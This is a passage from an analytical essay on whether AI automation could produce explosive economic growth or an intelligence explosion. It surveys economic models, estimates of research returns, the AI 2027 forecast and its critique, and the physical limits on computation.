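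The first ending is also less gloomy than it sounds. Their equations imply that if machines became infinitely productive at all but 3 percent of tasks, output would be about 18 times today's, even if people never improved. With weak links, the speed of automation matters more than its final extent. Reaching that output in ten years would mean growth of 33 percent a year, while reaching it in fifty would mean less than 6 percent.

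Critics disagree with them most about that speed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, puts the fastest growth in the paper's scenarios at 13 percent by 2040, somewhat above the figure in the March version. Because it assumes earlier automation, the post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Jones replies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. This is right for the early stages of automation, but having many tasks left to automate means a long delay only if automation is slow.

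### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of acceleration in the economy. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, which makes it an event rather than an infinity point.

In his model, technology improves only capital. If capital can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and the economy comes to consist of machines making machines. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise explosively, although workers receive a shrinking share of income. This is a Type I explosion, because capital improves at a fixed rate.

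Nordhaus first checked consumer spending, using 89 categories of American goods and services from 1929 to 2012. If people spent a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest, those sectors would raise total growth. The share tended to fall slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. He then applied six tests to production, using American data up to about 2015.

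| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | His estimate of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
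| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative | None |

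The time estimates come from extending past trends in a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If the share keeps rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

The tests are good at detecting whether an acceleration has begun, but much weaker as forecasts. They measure how easily firms replaced workers with the machines available before 2015, and AI could change how easily they do so. Nordhaus explained that the last step of automation is different, because output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two but becomes infinite when it needs none. Past trends in partial automation are therefore a poor guide to when full automation will come.

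A rising capital share is not a reliable sign either. In Jones and Tonetti's middle ending, the share stays near 37 percent while growth accelerates, because the low prices of what machines produce offset the number of tasks they take over. An economy could therefore fail Nordhaus's third test while heading for very fast growth.

### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) extends this work with monthly updates. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine others, including interest rates, electricity generation and the growth of output. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because each machine would produce more in an explosion, which might lower the ratio. It dropped Nordhaus's other two indicators because they are hard to measure regularly.

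On 1 July 2026 the lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. Growth in output, output per hour of work and total factor productivity (the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain) was neutral. The mild evidence was higher interest rates, slightly faster growth in electricity generation, and larger shares for computing equipment and software within their categories of the capital stock.

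The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, both of which had been rising for years. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an old trend can get a strong rating just by continuing. Neither rating shows a break in trend that AI might have caused. The neutral ratings for productivity are more informative, because all these models predict faster productivity growth.

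### Gordon and the missing productivity

The economist Robert Gordon is the best-known advocate of the opposite forecast. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argued that fundamental inventions have become rarer and that growth in the leading economies may slow as a result. Nordhaus used Gordon's figures for American productivity since 1890 alongside his own compilation. Productivity growth by decade rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the middle of the twentieth, then fell to a much lower rate after 1970.

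By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. This was the fastest sustained improvement of any major technology, yet it coincided with several decades of disappointing productivity growth. That is the best historical evidence for the bottleneck argument, and a reason for caution about predicting economic growth from the growth of computing power.

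There are two common replies to Gordon. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that statisticians miss much of the value of digital products. Nordhaus agreed that they underestimate some gains, such as those from mobile phones, but his sixth test found no sign of a large hidden acceleration. The economist Salomé Baslandze argued instead that Gordon counted only the direct effects of information technology, which also helped firms learn from one another and moved activity towards industries that benefit most from outside knowledge. Aghion and colleagues expect the same of AI. These effects might make Gordon's forecast too pessimistic, but a computer that speeds up an office worker still leaves the worker as a bottleneck. Gordon's record covers machines that assist people, so it does not directly test the case for explosive growth, which is about machines that replace them.

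### The case for growth ten times faster

Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100. He argued that AI workers would restore the feedback that the demographic transition broke, because investment could increase their number.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, provided that people develop sufficiently advanced AI. They examine the case in more detail and give three arguments for it.

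The first is that ideas, unlike machines, can be used everywhere at once. Doubling all the machines and machine workers should roughly double output, and the extra research then raises it further. Let β now be the exponent on capital in the production of goods, so that β = 1 means twice the capital gives twice the output. Using a published estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth is hyperbolic if β is above 0.68. The argument therefore holds even with fairly strong diminishing returns, but only for AI that can replace people in essentially all work.

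Their second argument needs no new technology. They estimated that the computing hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. If software could use that hardware as well as a brain does, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could add machine workers quickly enough to grow by more than 30 percent a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, which is also plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Cheaper chips would make it more likely, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots for physical work. It also assumes that more workers can raise living standards without better technology, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not fully endorse the result.

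The third argument accepts that some bottlenecks will remain. With an elasticity of 0.5 and machines doing 90 percent of the tasks, they obtain the hundredfold increase in the table above. Growth would average 58 percent a year if that increase took ten years, and just under 10 percent if it took fifty. They assume that machines become infinitely productive at their tasks, which exaggerates the gain. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers, fewer than the American labour force.

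Erdil and Besiroglu then weigh nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. Their general complaint is that critics rarely calculate how much growth a given bottleneck would allow. The complaint is fair, because a shortage of land would prevent an explosion if it stopped growth at twice today's output, but not if it stopped growth at a thousand times today's output.

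They argue that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards of AI would make a worldwide restriction hard to sustain for decades. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example gives less support on timing, because a delay of several decades could turn a tenfold rise in the growth rate into an ordinary boom. Rules that require a person in every courtroom or hospital would also create the kind of weak link that Jones and Tonetti describe.

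Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence in that figure.

### When workers train their replacements

Weak links need not be permanent. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data, whether people or machines do it. The data improve machines at that task until using the machines is cheaper than paying a worker, so people who do the task help train the machines that will replace them.

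If the amount of capital is fixed, automation is slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so automating the last few percent of tasks takes far longer than automating the first few. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, going from 10 percent to 1 percent would take nine times as long as it took to reach 10 percent.

Growth is very different when the economy can also invest in more capital. Output produces data, data make capital more productive, and the extra output pays for more capital, which produces more data. Once machines do nearly everything, output (Y) is approximately AK, the productivity of capital times the amount of capital, and A rises with some positive power of output, Y^ω. Output then increases at a rate at least roughly proportional to Y^(1+ω), which gives an infinity point for any ω above zero. Farboodi and colleagues prove that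 this can happen even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, more data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. In their model, capital improves faster as output rises, whereas in Nordhaus's it improves at a fixed rate, which gives only a Type I explosion.

The proof counters the claim that an elasticity below 1 always prevents an explosion. It does not refute Jones and Tonetti, who also find an infinity point when machines take over every task. Farboodi and colleagues assume that enough data will eventually make machines cheaper than people at any task and, for their result on capital, that all tasks are alike. But a nursery teacher's work might produce too little usable data, or parents might refuse to let a machine do it. One essential task like this would keep output finite.

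### Fast growth or infinite output?

These models have separate results on whether growth could rise sharply and whether output has an infinity point, but they are often cited for or against "the singularity" as if they all addressed one claim.

| Model | Growth | Infinity point? |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, with an elasticity above 1 | Passes 20% a year and keeps rising | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, machine workers without new technology | Settles at a steady rate that can exceed 30% | No |
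| Erdil and Besiroglu, machines do 90% of tasks | A temporary surge | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, private-business pace, human share shrinks towards zero | Climbs slowly towards 19% | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace, machines do every task | Nearly 10% by 2040, then explodes | Yes, before 2060 |
| Farboodi and colleagues, with investment in capital | Explodes | Yes |

Many economists now accept that a sharp rise in growth is a serious possibility. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that sixteen Nobel laureates joined a statement in July warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. A sharp rise in growth would require machines that do most tasks, including physical ones, and a transition lasting years rather than generations. Productivity figures up to mid-2026 show no sign that it has started,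 but firms had only just begun to use AI, so the figures could not show much about its effects.

The case for an infinity point is far weaker because it requires much stricter assumptions. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a single essential task that machines can't do keeps output finite. The equations also treat new capital as productive as soon as the economy pays for it. If factories take some minimum time to build, there is no infinity point, for the same reason that a minimum generation time rules one out. Such delays matter much less for fast growth. When Erdil and Besiroglu added a lag of several years between investment and new machine workers to their second argument, the predicted growth rate fell only slightly.

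## Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

An AI company can add machine workers by improving its software, whereas an economy needs factories to add them. If researchers find a way to run a model on half as many chips, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. When those copies do AI research, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

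### The research equation

Most recent models of this loop use an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work or struggling to coordinate. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

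The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (It is unrelated to the shares of machine work in the economists' models, and Aghion and colleagues write 1 − β as φ.) If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the group adds the same amount every year, so the percentage falls. If β is above zero, technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. Jones thought that a rising population had supplied the additional researchers.

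AI can supply them instead. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research work that it gets from each unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, L = CA and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the power rule with a feedback exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. An infinity point therefore requires λ > β. Solomonoff's progress equation is the special case with no duplication and no increase in difficulty (λ = 1 and β = 0). Because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, p is below 2, so the feedback is weaker than in the simplest hyperbola, dA/dt = kA².

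Researchers more often estimate the research-returns ratio, r = λ/β. When technology grows at a steady rate, A^β rises in proportion to L^λ, so each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of technology. The ratio is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, but the two usually differ, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1.

They are easy to confuse because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent p, while in most estimates r stands for λ/β. Someone who mistook the 1.2 in this example for the exponent would expect the infinity point in half the time.

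In this equation, A measures only how much work machines do, whereas Good wrote about machines becoming more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### An eighteenfold fall in productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that new ideas take more and more research effort. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and scientists' wages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so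 research productivity fell eighteenfold.

Even so, the same figures imply that the feedback loop would be strong. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. If λ was 1, β was about 0.2 and p was 1.8. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in proportion to the transistor count, there would have been about three million times as many by 2014, but the work required only 18 times as many.

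Estimates of r are much lower in other fields. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of about 3.1, assuming that λ is 1. This gives an r of only about 0.3, and a feedback loop that weak would fade. Evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore cannot settle the question without a measurement of how quickly this happens in AI research itself.

### Thorstad's objection

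The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on "implausible growth assumptions". The published version, Thorstad (2024), uses the milder word "undersupported". Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours.

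Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Research productivity falls in most fields. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline would become very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He also expects bottlenecks in self-improvement, much as economists expect them in production.

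The argument from compounding is incomplete, because the supply of AI researchers compounds as well. Thorstad's criticism of a model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shows why this matters. In the model, intelligence grows by the rule dI/dt = kI². Bostrom justified this rule by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort on chips rose eighteenfold. But correcting the model with the chip figures lowers its exponent only from 2 to about 1.8, and it still has an infinity point.

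Thorstad has a better reply, which is that improvements in chips are not the same as improvements in intelligence. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains are linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as in Ord's example of chess ratings. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete, is now a candidate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, somewhat faster than the computing power used to train leading models. But it covers mainly software tasks, and longer tasks are not always harder.

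Thorstad's most durable objection is to an argument by Chalmers, who inferred from Alan Turing's success that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in the machines designed. Thorstad answers that one episode from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the pattern continues. The same objection applies to every estimate of r. An r above 1 today is much stronger evidence about the next few doublings than about the twentieth.

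Defenders can respond with a weaker claim. If the feedback lasted for only six doublings, a company would still have 64 times as many AI researchers running on the same chips. That could be enough for the near-term event people call the singularity, though it would fall far short of the explosion Thorstad rejects.

### Two conditions instead of one

The research equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

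Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The model assumes that the tasks are hard to substitute for one another and that the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

Progress accelerates without end only if the returns to efficiency and capability, measured as doublings per doubling of research effort, are both above 1. The lower return determines the long-run pace. If only efficiency improves, a company gets ever more AI labour for the same tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, even unlimited copies raise research output at most about 370-fold, based on Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks replace one another. If only capability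 improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all.

For capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the returns are 3.45, well above 1.

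AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a continuous growth rate of 0.92, while staff at the leading laboratories grew at a continuous rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07, which means that doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The break-even point is 2 times.

Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

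| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |

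Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Small differences in r near 1 also have large effects on the timing. Suppose λ is 1, AI does all the research and efficiency starts growing at the recent rate. The equation then reaches infinity in about 2.3 years if r is 1.89, but takes about 17 years if r is 1.07, which leaves much more time for something to interrupt the growth.

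Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. The 49 percent depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

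### How fast is AI getting more efficient?

Nearly half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. Three of the four estimates behind it agree fairly well. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold per year. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and for computer vision models it halved every nine months.

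The fourth estimate is about a tenth as large. Researchers retrained older models with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a total gain in training efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The others made training only 2.6 times as efficient, or 9 percent a year, which alone would give an r of about 0.1. This estimate deserves attention even though it is far below the others, because companies that had to improve AI with a fixed stock of chips might lose much of the gain that came from larger runs.

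The figures also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, when laboratories were hiring unusually fast, while two of the efficiency estimates begin in 2012. If research effort grew more slowly before late 2022, dividing by the recent rate makes the estimate of r too low.

A larger problem is that Tadepalli leaves out the computing power AI researchers need for experiments. Suppose that staff and experiments contribute equally to progress, and that computing power for experiments has grown about 4.5-fold a year, in line with the largest training runs. Combined input then grew faster than staff alone, and each doubling of it brought only 0.78 doublings of efficiency. If computing power stayed fixed during an intelligence explosion, only labour could grow, so each doubling of labour would bring 0.39 doublings of efficiency and progress would slow down.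 The slowdown would be less severe if clever researchers could make do with fewer experiments. Estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research range from not at all to fairly easily, so this remains one of the main points of dispute.

### Chips as well as software

Holding computing power fixed also leaves out a source of feedback, because AI can help design better chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models this wider loop. As Tadepalli describes it, AI in the model is one sector of an economy where advances in each sector can speed up research in others.

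Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and a company spends a fixed amount each year on the chips that run them. Better software and better chips then both increase the number of researchers, and the condition for an infinity point is that the two values of r add up to more than 1. If r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, the two loops would accelerate together even though each would fade alone.

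The figures for 1971 to 2014 suggest that r for chips is far above 0.5. But chip research needs expensive equipment, and a new design has no effect until a factory makes it. The wider loop therefore has stronger feedback than software research, but a much longer generation time. It could keep progress accelerating after software had stalled, though probably over years rather than months.

### What the companies' figures measure

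AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but these cannot yet design and build their own successors. Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's new code in February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

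OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that it met this goal. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents such disclosures as a way to inform public debate. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

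These are large changes in how people do research, but we can infer little about λ or β from them. Lines of code are at best a poor measure of effort. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* notes that Anthropic itself called its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement". The poll is more relevant, but people can misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is a reason to distrust self-reports rather than evidence that the tools don't help.

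Suppose the poll is right and research labour has quadrupled. To estimate λ, one would also need to know how much faster AI was improving as a result. If progress became four times as fast, λ would be 1, and if it became twice as fast, λ would be 0.5. If progress did not speed up at all, extra labour would be nearly useless without more of something else, such as computing power for experiments.

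To estimate β, a company would have to hold research effort constant and measure how much progress slows as its models improve. It could give the same number of AI researchers the same computing power each year and record how much more efficient they made that year's best model.

The published figures are more useful for judging capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The Anthropic Institute has sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. It published only the totals, as Tadepalli points out. With the full list, outsiders could check the estimate of capability progress directly instead of inferring it from task lengths.

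### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumes strong feedback and describes a world in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the models behind it predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do all the coding of a leading AI company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that would require such a system.

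In one version, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time starts at 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and every later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to ten times the first, so all of them fit into 45 months, and task length becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The formula is

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

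where t is the number of months since the start. This is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 1.15. The table compares it with doublings that always take 4.5 months, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Months since start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
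| 42 | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | infinity point | 256 hours |

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the infinity date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent reduction, not on the starting task length. Even if AI systems began with tasks that take a nanosecond, the curve would still pass trillion-year tasks before the end of 2029. After the infinity point, the formula gives complex numbers, which have no meaning as task lengths.

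titotal accepted that this does not by itself make the formula useless, and the forecasters did switch to another method once AI reached their threshold. But the approach of infinity affects the forecast well before then. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, put the threshold at tasks of ten years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, at a month and a half. On the accelerating curve, AI passes these two lengths less than eight months apart. With constant doubling times, the gap would be about 28 months. The curve therefore makes a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do look almost unimportant.

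The forecast date also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling gets. If the reduction were 5 percent instead of 10, the infinity point would come after 90 months, in about 2032. The original model treated the 10 percent figure as certain, but titotal found no good evidence for it. A recent speed-up in METR's data rested on only a few models and could equally have been a one-time gain or a move to a faster exponential.

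AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted several of the criticisms. The forecasters had made an error in the code that estimates how much AI speeds up research along the way, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. This and other corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

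They kept the accelerating curve and decided they should have given it more weight than the original 45 percent, partly because long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. An AI system that can manage a thousand-year project probably needs few new skills to manage one lasting two thousand years. titotal had doubted a similar argument about shorter projects, because AI models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of an hour's programming than of a year's.

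### Does infinite task length mean infinite ability?

The forecasters' other reason is that infinity is a natural value for an AI's time horizon. They define a task's length as the time it takes people, so if AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite by definition. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. They conclude that the time horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially as AI developers add computing power and improve their algorithms.

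The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish when task length would reach infinity or how it would grow until then. The length of tasks AI can complete could grow exponentially for years, then jump to infinity when developers remove the last weakness that makes AI fail on long projects. The 10 percent rule produces only one of many paths that end at infinity. The argument also concerns growth relative to computing power and algorithmic progress, so the date would change if either improved more slowly.

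The length of tasks that an AI system can complete can become infinite in the same way as a machine's mean time between failures. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of ruining a task for each hour the task would take a person. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 hours. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, that length rises to about 690 hours, and it becomes infinite only when the error rate reaches zero.

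Ord points out that a system with an infinite time horizon on METR's tests might still be poor at learning from experience or at original thinking, and that another system could be better at harder problems or need far less computing power. The longest tasks in METR's tests take people about 16 hours, so the tests would also stop measuring progress long before the time horizon became infinite. The AI 2027 curve passes that length after 21 months, so nobody could use the current tests to check its last two years.

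Infinite task length would still be an important threshold if the tasks covered everything that AI researchers do. In Tadepalli's equations, it would mean that no research task needed a person, which would permanently satisfy the capability condition. Progress might jump once research no longer had to wait for people. But any acceleration after that would depend on efficiency, and if r was below 1, each further improvement would take longer than the last.

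## What growth without limit would require of physics

An AI system that improves its own software still runs on chips, and a chip of a given mass can perform only so many operations per second. Whether physics forbids growth without limit depends on the kind of growth, because each kind faces different obstacles. An infinity point would require some quantity to become infinite on a finite date, while growth of 2 percent a year for ever would require only larger and larger finite quantities. A civilisation that thinks more and more slowly might still do an infinite amount of thinking in total, provided that it never stops.

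### The fastest possible kilogram

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if it used all the energy in its matter. A logical operation changes the computer from one physical state to a clearly distinguishable one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, which is shorter when more energy is available. With average energy E, a computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

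Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so computers could double in speed about 119 more times before reaching the limit. Each of the chip's operations consists of many elementary ones, and if that number is a thousand, ten fewer doublings remain. Lloyd made a similar comparison with laptops from about 2000. He estimated that doubling every two years would close the gap in 250 years, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, 2017).

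Engineers will probably never get close to this limit, because a computer that reached it would have turned all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each of about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, still 83 doublings above an H100.

Rearranging the machine does not raise its maximum speed. If designers divide the energy among more processors, each one runs more slowly and the total speed stays the same. Even a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole would have the same limit.

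Hyperbolic growth would break down well before it reached Lloyd's limit. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the 59th has to take about a fifth of a nanosecond, which is less time than light needs to cross a machine ten centimetres wide. No improvement could spread through the machine that quickly, so growth would have stopped being hyperbolic by then, after about half the doublings needed to reach the limit.

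### Heat and memory

Energy efficiency also has a limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 240,000, which 18 doublings of efficiency would close.

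This limit is by far the closest, but it applies only when information is lost. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and in principle need not produce heat. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error erases information. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer at full speed would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even then it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the sun.

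The limit on memory comes from Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes. He found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same mass and volume is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because ordinary matter and radiation do not come near the bound.

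| Limit | Best possible | Present machine | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second | 10¹⁵ (H100) | 119 |
| The same, in ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations a second | 10¹⁵ (H100) | 83 |
| Heat at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation (H100) | 28 at most |
| Memory of one kilogram in one litre, by Bekenstein's bound | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits | 8 × 10¹² (one-terabyte drive) | 97 |
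| The same, by Lloyd's estimate | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 8 × 10¹² (one-terabyte drive) | 61 |

A bigger computer raises the totals, but they remain finite. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The number of operations an H100 performs in one second would reach that figure after about 350 doublings, whereas an infinity point requires infinitely many. Since nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of energy by any given date, and finite energy can perform only finitely many operations in a finite time. In an expanding universe like ours, this rules out an infinity point for computing.

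### Two percent a year for 8,200 years

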